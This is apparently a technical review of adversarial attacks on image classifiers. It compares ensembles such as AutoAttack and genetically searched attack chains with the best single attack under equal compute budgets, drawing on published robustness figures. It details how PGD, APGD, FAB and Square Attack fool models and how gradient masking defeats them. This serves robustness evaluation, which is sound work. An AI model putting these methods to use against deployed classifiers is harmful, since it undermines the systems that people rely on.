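# Combining adversarial attacks: do ensembles and chains beat the best single attack?

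## What it means to combine attacks, and what a fair comparison requires

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for an input on which a trained model fails. The best-studied attacks target image classifiers. The attacker starts with a picture that the model labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts a person would barely notice, so that the model labels it wrongly. Researchers run such attacks mostly to measure a model's robustness. No single attack finds every failure, so they often run several and pool the successes, or feed the output of one attack into the next. A combination tends to find more failures than any one of its parts, but it also tends to take more computation. Judging whether combining attacks helped therefore requires separating the effect of the combination from the effect of the extra computation.

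### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. These limits are part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. For images, researchers usually express the attacker's capabilities as one number, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make.

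There are two common ways to measure the size of a change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of ε means that no value may change by more than ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, mostly test with limits of 8/255 under l∞ and 0.5 under l2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Under the l∞ limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Under the l2 limit, the attacker can change one value by about 127 levels, or all of them by a little over 2.

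The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a way of solving a maximisation problem. The model has a loss function L, which is large when its answer is far from the true label y, and PGD looks for the permitted change that makes L as large as possible. The search starts from the original image plus a random change within the limit. At each step the attacker runs the image through the network (a forward pass) and then works back through it (a backward pass) to get the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker moves the image a short way in that direction and, if the result has strayed outside the limit, projects it back to the nearest permitted image. For l∞ the update is

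$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the step size and Π for the projection. The sign function keeps only whether each value should go up or down, so every value moves by α, and the projection clips each one back to within ε of where it began. For l2, following the general form in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε. Against MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with an l∞ limit of 0.3.

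Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines robust accuracy as 1 minus the success rate, so images the model misclassified before the attack count as successes. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) excludes those images. For a model that classifies 85% of images correctly when they are clean and 53% under attack, the attack success rate is 47% if the clean errors count and about 38% if they do not.

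A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that an attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. When an attack fails on an image, the model may be robust there, or the attack may have searched badly. This is why researchers are interested in searching in more than one way.

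### Ensembles, chains and selection

In an ensemble, several attacks run separately on the same input and any one success counts. AutoAttack, which runs four fixed attacks side by side, is a well-known case. Liu and colleagues give the definition in two lines. Let Q(aᵢ, tᵢ, x) be 1 if component attack aᵢ fools the model on input x within tᵢ steps, and 0 if it does not. For an ensemble A of m such components and a dataset D,

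$$Q(A, x) = \max_{i=1,\dots,m} Q(a_i, t_i, x), \qquad Q(A, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} Q(A, x)$$

An ensemble's success on an input is the maximum over its component attacks, and its success rate is the average of those maxima over the data. Averaging each attack's success over the data first and then taking the highest average gives the success rate of the best single attack, which is never higher than the ensemble's.

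In a chain, the attacks run in sequence, each starting from the output of the one before. Composite Adversarial Attacks uses genetic search to find such chains. The changes accumulate along the chain, so the attacker has to clip or rescale them whenever the total exceeds ε. Liu and colleagues note that an ensemble never needs this step. A chain may find failures that no component finds alone, because the earlier attack gives the later one a new starting point. The later attack may also undo an earlier success, which matters if the chain is scored only on its final output. Cinà and colleagues found the same weakness in many attack implementations, which return the last image they reached rather than the best one.

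Selection means choosing one attack to run. An evaluator can choose one attack per model, for example by trying the whole pool on a small sample, or one per input, by predicting which attack will work on it. A per-input selector can never fool more images than an ensemble of the same attacks at the same settings, but a perfect selector would fool as many while running only one attack per image.

Croce and Hein give two reasons why a diverse pool of attacks helps. First, some attacks fail badly on particular models where another attack still works, and choosing one attack per model is enough to get this benefit. Second, attacks with similar success rates on the same model may succeed on different images, and collecting all of those successes requires an ensemble or a very good per-input choice.

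### The equal-budget test

An ensemble can never do worse than any of its component attacks run at that component's own budget. Liu and colleagues prove this in one line: the maximum over a longer list is at least the maximum over a shorter one. So two 500-step attacks run side by side, for a total of 1,000 steps, will match or beat either attack at 500 steps, but they may not match either attack run alone for 1,000 steps.

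Suppose attack A fools 60 of 100 images in 500 steps and 64 in 1,000, and attack B fools 50 in 500. If both attacks fool 42 of the same images in 500 steps each, B adds 8 new ones, so the ensemble fools 68 in 1,000 total steps and beats A. If they share 48, B adds only 2, and the ensemble's 62 falls short of the 64 that A fools alone in 1,000 steps. The ensemble and A tie when the overlap is 46, because B then adds 4 images, as many as A gains from its additional 500 steps.

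The success rates of 60% and 50% don't determine how many images the ensemble fools, because the overlap could be anywhere from 10 images to 50. If the two attacks succeeded independently, the overlap would be about 30 and the ensemble would fool about 80, but real attacks are seldom independent. Carlini and colleagues observe that the result of the strongest single attack is often very close to the image-by-image worst case over all attacks. They also warn against adding near-duplicates to a pool, such as PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which differ mainly in the random start. B's contribution depends on its complementarity, the degree to which it succeeds on different inputs from A, and a fairly weak attack may have more of that than a strong one.

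The figure of 64 has to come from actually running A for 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein designed a version of PGD called APGD that adapts its step size to its progress and to the number of steps it is given. With more steps it explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher. Extrapolating from a 500-step run would understate what such an attack can do alone. The comparison also has to count the steps that each side can save. The ensemble can skip B on the 60 images that A has already fooled, which reduces the total for 100 images from 100,000 steps to 70,000, but a long run of A can also stop on each image once it succeeds.

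The test also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. According to *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), a series of attacks on one image can lower the measured accuracy of a classifier with random components by chance alone, because the classifier is likely to reject even an unaltered image at least once if it sees the image often enough. An ensemble that counts any success gets more chances to succeed than a single run, which is a problem for tests on language models that sample their answers.

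### What to count as budget

Liu and colleagues measure computation in gradient evaluations, which for PGD equal the number of steps. This is simple to count, but a step takes more computation in some attacks than in others. FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, needs an extra forward pass in every step, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). An attack that uses no gradients counts as zero, however often it queries the model. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, take under 100 or 1,000 iterations, but say 100,000 queries is not unusual for a black-box attack. An ensemble's results include the successes of a black-box component, but a gradient count leaves out its queries, which may outnumber those of any other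 component.

Counting forward and backward passes together removes that distortion. Cinà and colleagues limited 102 attack implementations to 2,000 passes per image, the equivalent of 1,000 PGD steps, and wrapped the model in code that counted every pass. The count therefore included internal restarts and parameter searches that would otherwise be hidden inside a single iteration. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list both practices among the reasons that comparisons between attacks remain unreliable.

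Attacks that use the same number of passes can still take different amounts of time. The benchmark scores each attack from 0 to 100 on "optimality", meaning how close it comes to the smallest successful changes found by any attack in the pool. On CIFAR-10 under l2, APGD and an attack called DDN tied at 92.9. APGD used about 1,530 passes and took 709 seconds, while DDN used nearly 2,000 passes but took 278 seconds. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the evaluator needs to limit passes or time.

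The argument for combining attacks based on the optimality score also relies on an unequal budget. Because no attack reached 100, Cinà and colleagues infer that combining attacks can improve evaluations. But the score compares each attack with an ensemble. In the l2 tests on CIFAR-10, that ensemble pools 42 implementations with 2,000 passes each, for a total of up to 84,000 passes per image, against 2,000 for a single attack. The result shows that the attacks are complementary to some degree, but leaves open whether a mixture limited to 2,000 passes would beat the best single attack.

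A fair comparison should also count the compute used to find the combination. Somebody has to choose the components, their order and their step counts, and an automatic search does this by running many candidates. A builder who tries hundreds of chains and reports only the compute needed to run the winner has left out most of the total. How much this matters depends on reuse. If a combination is built once and applied unchanged to many models, its search compute can be divided among them, but if it is tuned to a single model, all of the search compute should count towards that model's evaluation. The compute used to select the single-attack baseline should count too, since an evaluator usually learns which attack is best by running them all. Testing the attacks on a small separate sample of images can identify the best one with little compute.

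### Two baselines: the longer run and the restart

A fair comparison tests a combination against two baselines. The first is the best single attack given the whole budget, as in the example of A and B. The second is the same attack run repeatedly from different starting points, keeping any success. Restarting is effectively an ensemble of an attack with itself, so if a mixture of different attacks does no better on the same budget, their variety has not helped.

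Restarts help because the loss has many local peaks and a single search can get stuck on a poor one, the problem that random restarts address in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022). Mądry and colleagues varied both the length of the run and the number of starts on an MNIST model that they had trained on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training:

| Steps per run | Starts | Total steps per image | Robust accuracy |
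|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Adding steps or restarts lowers accuracy. But without a single run of 800 steps for comparison, these figures don't show whether restarts were the better use of compute.

The contrast is sharper in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), where lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts and lowered accuracy to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. Even three starts per image raised attack success rates on all the datasets tested in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

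How much restarts gain depends heavily on the model. Mosbach and colleagues ran 200-step PGD on MNIST from one starting point and then from 10,000. An adversarially trained model fell from 92.7% to 88.0%. A model with Clean Logit Pairing, a cheap defence that regularises the model's output scores, fell from 29.1% to 4.1%. Its loss surface was so distorted that on some images only a lucky start led to an adversarial example. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack without the model becoming robust. PGD at its default settings had put the same model at 62.4%, and a larger step size and more steps accounted for the drop to 29.1% before any restart. An ensemble tested only against default PGD would have looked brilliant on this model, and most of its apparent gain might have been available from PGD alone. (At two million gradient evaluations per image,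 admittedly, the 10,000 restarts were no bargain.)

Restarts can also do about as well as a good ensemble, given enough compute. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to recheck 49 published robustness figures for deterministic models, and it lowered all but one. That one came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

Random restarts can weaken an attack when the number of passes is tightly capped. One software library's version of APGD made five random starts by default, while the original made one. Cinà and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 passes and a limit on the sum of all pixel changes. The library version's optimality score was about 26, against 90.9 for the original, because the restarts used up the passes. A fair comparison therefore needs both a long single run and a run with restarts as baselines, with the budget divided carefully between length and restarts.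 Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check for convergence. If more attacks then succeed, the shorter run had not converged, and additional budget should go to lengthening it before adding a restart or a second attack.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) compares a combined attack fairly with the restart baseline. Its attack, MultiTargeted, aims PGD at each wrong class in turn, which makes it an ensemble of closely related attacks with different loss functions (nine on a ten-class dataset). The method divides a fixed number of restarts among these losses, and it still outperforms ordinary PGD restarted on a single loss.

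## AutoAttack: four fixed attacks run side by side

AutoAttack is the ensemble that researchers most often use to test the robustness of image classifiers. Croce and Hein designed it in 2020, when researchers proposing a new defence usually tested it with PGD and chose the step size, loss function and number of steps themselves. Poor choices made weak defences look strong, and other researchers repeatedly broke those defences later. AutoAttack removes these choices by running four attacks with settings fixed in advance, whatever the model or dataset. It counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds.

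| Component | What it searches for | Uses gradients | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | The highest cross-entropy loss within the limit | Yes | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | The highest DLR loss towards one chosen wrong class | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches one chosen wrong class | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | A wrong answer, by random changes within the limit | No | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

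The two APGD attacks set the step size by the same rule. It starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and the algorithm checks its progress at fixed points (steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100). It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at the current step size. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far and searches around it. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models.

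### Why confident outputs defeat the cross-entropy loss

A better step size doesn't help if the gradient itself is useless, and with cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, this can happen to a model that is merely very confident. A classifier gives each of its K classes a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p. If y is the correct class, the loss and its gradient are

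$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The first term of the gradient pushes the correct class's logit down, and the remaining terms push the other logits up. When the correct class's probability p_y is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so all the terms shrink towards zero.

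An l∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless limited numerical precision rounds it to zero. If the correct logit leads each of the other nine by 20, p_y is about 0.99999998, which the usual single-precision format rounds to exactly 1, and the first term becomes zero. At a lead of 110, each other class's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for the format to hold, so the other terms become zero as well. With the whole gradient at zero, PGD stays at its starting point.

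Multiplying all of a model's logits by a large positive constant produces such leads without changing any decision, because the logits keep their order. Croce and Hein tested the reverse on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. After division, the same attack fooled far more images, even though dividing the logits had not changed the model's decisions or its true robustness.

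On the full test set, tuning the step size didn't make the cross-entropy attacks any more effective against this model. It classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy was 78.94% under all six versions of PGD and under APGD when they used cross-entropy. Targeted APGD and targeted FAB, which don't use that loss, each reduced its accuracy to about 41%.

### A loss that ignores scale, and attacks that pick a target

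Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the highest logit among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit, so the loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. Both parts of the fraction are differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit or multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. For example, if a three-class model outputs logits of 12, 9 and 4 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −3/8 and the cross-entropy is about 0.05. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss at −3/8 but reduces the cross-entropy to about 10⁻¹³⁰.

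The older Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss uses only the numerator of DLR. It also avoids the softmax, but it scales with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle still mask the gradient. In Croce and Hein's comparison, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher under CW than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and tends to follow whichever rival class is strongest at the moment. A targeted attack aims for one particular class t, even if another looks closer at first. The targeted form of the loss is

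$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator includes the fourth logit to keep the search from stopping when the correct class ranks first and the target third. In that case, the numerator equals minus the original denominator, so with that denominator the loss would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. AutoAttack targets, one at a time, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

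On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted APGD beat its untargeted form on 35 of 36 models. The targeted attack had an advantage of nine runs to five, but some of the gaps are wide. On a model by Kim and Wang, for example, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine models despite having fewer runs.

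### Minimising a distance, and searching without gradients

FAB searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input, whereas APGD maximises the loss within a fixed limit on the change. At each step, the targeted version of FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class as a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. FAB takes gradients of the logits directly, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein use the targeted version partly to save computation, because the untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which is too much computation for a model with a thousand classes.

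Square Attack uses only the scores the model returns. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it improves the attacker's score. Without gradients it usually needs many more attempts, but a defence that only corrupts gradients has no effect on it. The clearest example is a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues, which uses a "k-winners-take-all" rule that keeps only the largest activations in a layer. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the model's output jumps and the gradient at one point is unreliable at the next. FAB left this model's accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 32.34% and Square reduced it to 20.44%.

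### The headline result and the attack behind it

Croce and Hein rechecked 49 deterministic models, 43 trained against l∞ attacks and six against l2 attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, a model by Qin and colleagues, it was 0.03 points higher.

These numbers compare AutoAttack with the attack used in each defence's original paper, often a weak one. They are weak evidence of the value of combining attacks, because a single strong attack might have lowered the figures just as far. Croce and Hein also published each component's result on each model, so this can be checked.

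The best single component on each model beats 48 of the 49 published figures, the same result as the full ensemble, with the same exception. Targeted APGD alone beats 45. It lowers the published figure by more than 10 points on all 13 models where AutoAttack did so, and by more than 30 on seven of the eight where AutoAttack did. On the eighth, the k-winners-take-all model, it lowers the figure by 20. So one new attack in the ensemble accounts for almost all of the large corrections that made AutoAttack's reputation.

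### How much the ensemble adds to its best component

The gap between AutoAttack and its best component is the number of additional images on which the other three attacks fool the model. The median gap across the 49 models is 0.02 percentage points, or two images in a test set of 10,000. The gap is below 0.1 points on 32 models, including 11 where it is zero. It is above half a point on eight models, and above one point on five of those.

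The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for eight of the models, chosen to cover typical cases and extremes. Carmon et al., Alayrac et al. and Mądry et al. trained their models with forms of adversarial training. The last column gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | APGD on cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 0.01 |
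| Alayrac, CIFAR-10 | 60.17 | 56.27 | 56.81 | 66.37 | 56.03 | 0.24 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 0.24 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 0.06 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 0.51 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 1.94 |
| Wang and Zhang (second of two), CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 2.17 |
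| Pang (2020), no adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Targeted APGD is the best component on 35 of the 49 models, counting two ties. FAB is best on five CIFAR-10 models, including both of Wang and Zhang's and the one with the oversized logits. Square is best on eight of the nine MNIST models and ties on the ninth, where accuracy falls to zero. On those eight, Square beats targeted APGD by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and adding the other three attacks lowers accuracy by at most another 0.16 points. APGD on cross-entropy is never the best, and using it alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by a median of nearly 3 points, and by more than 20 points on nine models.

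AutoAttack's five largest gaps are 2.17, 1.94, 1.84, 1.19 and 1.09 points. The 1.94-point gap is on the k-winners-take-all model, and the others are on models by Wang and Zhang (two), Kim and Wang, and Zhang and Xu. On all five, APGD with cross-entropy leaves accuracy more than 20 points too high. Croce and Hein think several of these defences probably reshape the loss so that ordinary gradient steps work badly. Their evidence is that PGD does best on them with an enormous step size, which makes it behave almost like a random search. When no attack searches such a model well, each one fails on images where another succeeds. On models with better-behaved gradients, targeted APGD already succeeds on almost every image that the others do. Extra successes on individual images are therefore most common where a defence is already failing. For example, the model with the 2.17-point gap had a published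 robustness that was 40 points too high.

The other benefit, having at least one component that works on each model, is much larger. Every component fails badly on some model. APGD on cross-entropy falls up to 89 points short of the best attack on the same model, and FAB up to 59. Croce and Hein report a worst shortfall of 70 points for Square, but their supplementary results include a larger one. On a 2019 model by Pang and colleagues, Square left accuracy at 88.55%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 0.01%. Targeted APGD is the most reliable of the four, falling just under 12 points short at worst.

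About three-quarters of AutoAttack's average advantage over its strongest member, targeted APGD, comes from having the right attack for each model, and about a quarter from pooling successes on individual images. Always running targeted APGD would have put robust accuracy 1.00 points above AutoAttack's on average, while running the best component for each model would have reduced that gap to 0.26 points. Without the k-winners-take-all model, the split is closer to 70% and 30%. An evaluator could have had most of the benefit by trying all four attacks on a few hundred images and running only the best one on the rest.

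Even that would seldom have changed how models rank. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at the standard limit of 8/255, and targeted APGD alone ranked the twelve most robust in the same order as AutoAttack did.

More recent results on other kinds of image show the same pattern. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images for each of several dozen face-recognition models. Some had defences meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing the training photographs. On two models with a defence called NegLS, APGD on cross-entropy left 78.2% and 81.5% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.031, while targeted APGD left zero. Testing those two models with cross-entropy alone would have wrongly suggested that the privacy defence had also made them robust. Once targeted APGD was included, the other components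 made no difference to the result.

### What the extra attacks cost

The gaps so far compare AutoAttack with a component that uses much less computation. Targeted APGD takes 900 steps per image, or 1,800 forward and backward passes. APGD on cross-entropy adds 200 passes, FAB about 2,700 and Square up to 5,000, for a total of about 9,700. When all four run in full, the ensemble uses more than five times as many passes as targeted APGD and fools the median model on two more images per 10,000. Skipping images on which an earlier attack succeeded saves little on a robust model, because most images still go through all four attacks.

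It is harder to say how much targeted APGD would gain from the same 9,700 passes, but other results from Croce and Hein give some idea. When they gave APGD on cross-entropy five starts instead of one, robust accuracy on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell from 44.75% to 44.56%. That 0.19-point gain is nearly as large as the 0.24 points the whole ensemble adds to targeted APGD on the same model. On Mądry's MNIST model, the extra starts gained 1.17 points, but the attack was still weaker than a single run of Square.

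On the model with the oversized logits, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 40.22%, half a point lower than its best component, FAB, did alone. Ordinary PGD with momentum and the CW loss matched the full ensemble, reaching 40.21% with 100 steps and five restarts, or 500 gradient steps in total. But an evaluator would have to know to choose CW, which did far worse than DLR on other models, and AutoAttack is designed not to require that kind of knowledge.

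AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robust accuracy when its best component has too small a budget, as happened with the k-winners-take-all model. Robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack on the full test set, but it fell to 8.0% on 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square ten restarts of 10,000 queries each. This run allowed up to 100,000 queries per image, about ten times AutoAttack's budget, so it doesn't settle the equal-budget question.

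The ensemble is also only one of AutoAttack's techniques. *Less is more* lists two others, random starting points and the averaging used against randomised models, and notes that their separate effects had received little detailed study. Each technique can contribute to a low AutoAttack figure.

### Models that answer at random

Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack for defences that add random noise, which can give different answers for the same image. In this version, APGD follows the average of 20 gradients computed at the same image, a technique called expectation over transformation, and both APGD attacks are untargeted. Croce and Hein dropped FAB from the main test because it stops at the boundary between classes, where a little noise is enough to undo the attack.

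They tested nine such cases, and APGD on cross-entropy was the best component in all of them, although it was the weakest of the APGD attacks on deterministic models. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the right answer after the image has crossed the decision boundary, which leaves a margin against the noise. The gap between the ensemble and its best component was also wider in these cases, with a median of 1.13 points and a maximum of 3.8.

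Part of such a gap can come from the luck of extra attempts on a noisy model. Croce and Hein limited this effect by choosing, for each image, the adversarial example that fooled the model most often in five runs. The same effect may explain a gap in Torp and colleagues' results. On models with a defence called MID, accuracy under the ensemble is as much as 18 points lower than under its best component. That largest gap occurs when the attacker may change each pixel by no more than 0.00001, a limit at which four attacks on an undefended model of the same design all left the same accuracy. Randomness in the MID models would explain both observations. If that is the cause, the ensemble's large gain there comes mostly from counting an image as fooled when any attempt succeeds.

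### AutoAttack and RobustBench in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack owes much of its standing to RobustBench, a public leaderboard and library of robust models that uses it to evaluate every entry. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on RobustBench's four main tracks. The largest track, for CIFAR-10 under the l∞ limit of 8/255, held 98 models, the newest from 2024. Papers still treat AutoAttack as the default test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, calls it the standard tool of the reference benchmark.

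*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. It leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images, and it acknowledges that some borderline images will survive because of this. Croce and Hein's figures support dropping FAB in most cases. On the 44 models where another component does at least as well, removing FAB can't raise the ensemble's figure by more than the gap in the earlier analysis, which is usually a few hundredths of a point. On Wang and Zhang's two models, the increase could reach 2.8 and 4.3 points. Dropping FAB is therefore riskiest on the unusual defences for which an ensemble is most useful.

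AutoAttack is often too strong to be informative for models with no adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many kinds of image classifier, uses a simpler test because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the non-robust models below 10% accuracy. Torp and colleagues kept AutoAttack but had to lower the perturbation limit, because at 0.031 all their models had accuracy at or near zero.

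### Weaknesses of a fixed set

AutoAttack is often trusted because Square Attack needs no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues on this ground that obscured gradients are unlikely to have inflated its AutoAttack results. The k-winners-take-all model supports the argument, but the 2019 model on which Square left 88.55% accuracy counts against it. Square protects against gradient masking only on models it can break by itself. If a developer added a rounding step that turned the 2019 model's gradients to zero, the three gradient attacks would fail, Square might well fail as it did before, and AutoAttack would report high robust accuracy for a model with almost no robustness.

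Randomness weakens this protection further. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised groups of models that mask their gradients. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, but says that ensembles of attacks take a lot of computation and still overestimate the robustness of defences that combine several models. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. It also describes a dispute over diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. Critics found that single purification trials and faulty gradients had inflated the reported robustness.

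RobustBench addresses some of these problems by restricting entries to models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop during classification. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The project also invites outside evaluations, to keep developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack's four known components. Its leaderboard has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack, the best-known robust accuracy under any attack, and a flag for entries on which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

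The first two columns usually match or nearly match. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the leading model's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. The exception near the top is MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to an already trained model to suppress small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to raise the leading model's accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, and in July 2026 Bunzel still lists the result as the most robust model on the track. But RobustBench gives its best-known accuracy as 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the operator. That figure comes from AutoAttack's two APGD attacks run with BPDA, which replaces the part of a model that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Using BPDA on CIFAR-100 also turned an apparent gain of 2.11 points into a small loss.

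Correcting the gradients of two components thus lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by 2.18 points after all four standard attacks had finished. That is about as much as the largest gain from combining the four attacks on any of the 49 models in the original study. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, to which evaluators can add attacks adapted to the particular model. They never claimed it was the strongest possible attack.

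## Composite Adversarial Attacks: chains found by genetic search

None of AutoAttack's four component attacks uses what another has found. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead run attacks in a chain and use a genetic algorithm to choose the attacks, their order and their settings. On all seven CIFAR-10 models in their main test, the resulting chain beats the best single attack, an ensemble and AutoAttack, and by their count it uses a sixth of AutoAttack's computation. However, the margins are small, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of chaining from those of restarts, pooled outputs and a fairly weak baseline.

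### How the search builds a chain

Each stage of a chain has three settings: the attack A, the largest change ε that the stage may make, and the number of steps t. Mao and colleagues call the whole sequence a policy. For an image x and N stages, it is

$$s(x) = A_N\big(\cdots A_2\big(A_1(x;\, \varepsilon_1, t_1);\, \varepsilon_2, t_2\big)\cdots;\, \varepsilon_N, t_N\big)$$

The l∞ pool contains six attacks: FGSM, which takes a single gradient step; PGD; MI, which adds momentum to PGD; PGD on the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss; MultiTargeted, which aims PGD at each wrong class in turn; and SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. The l2 pool also has six, including DDN and Square Attack. A third pool holds 19 attacks that have no norm limit. Every pool also includes an identity operation that leaves the image unchanged, so a three-stage policy can represent a shorter chain or a single attack.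 Step sizes follow Croce and Hein's adaptive rule.

The search chooses among eight magnitudes and eight step counts for each stage. With seven operations, that gives up to 448 settings per stage and about 90 million three-stage policies.

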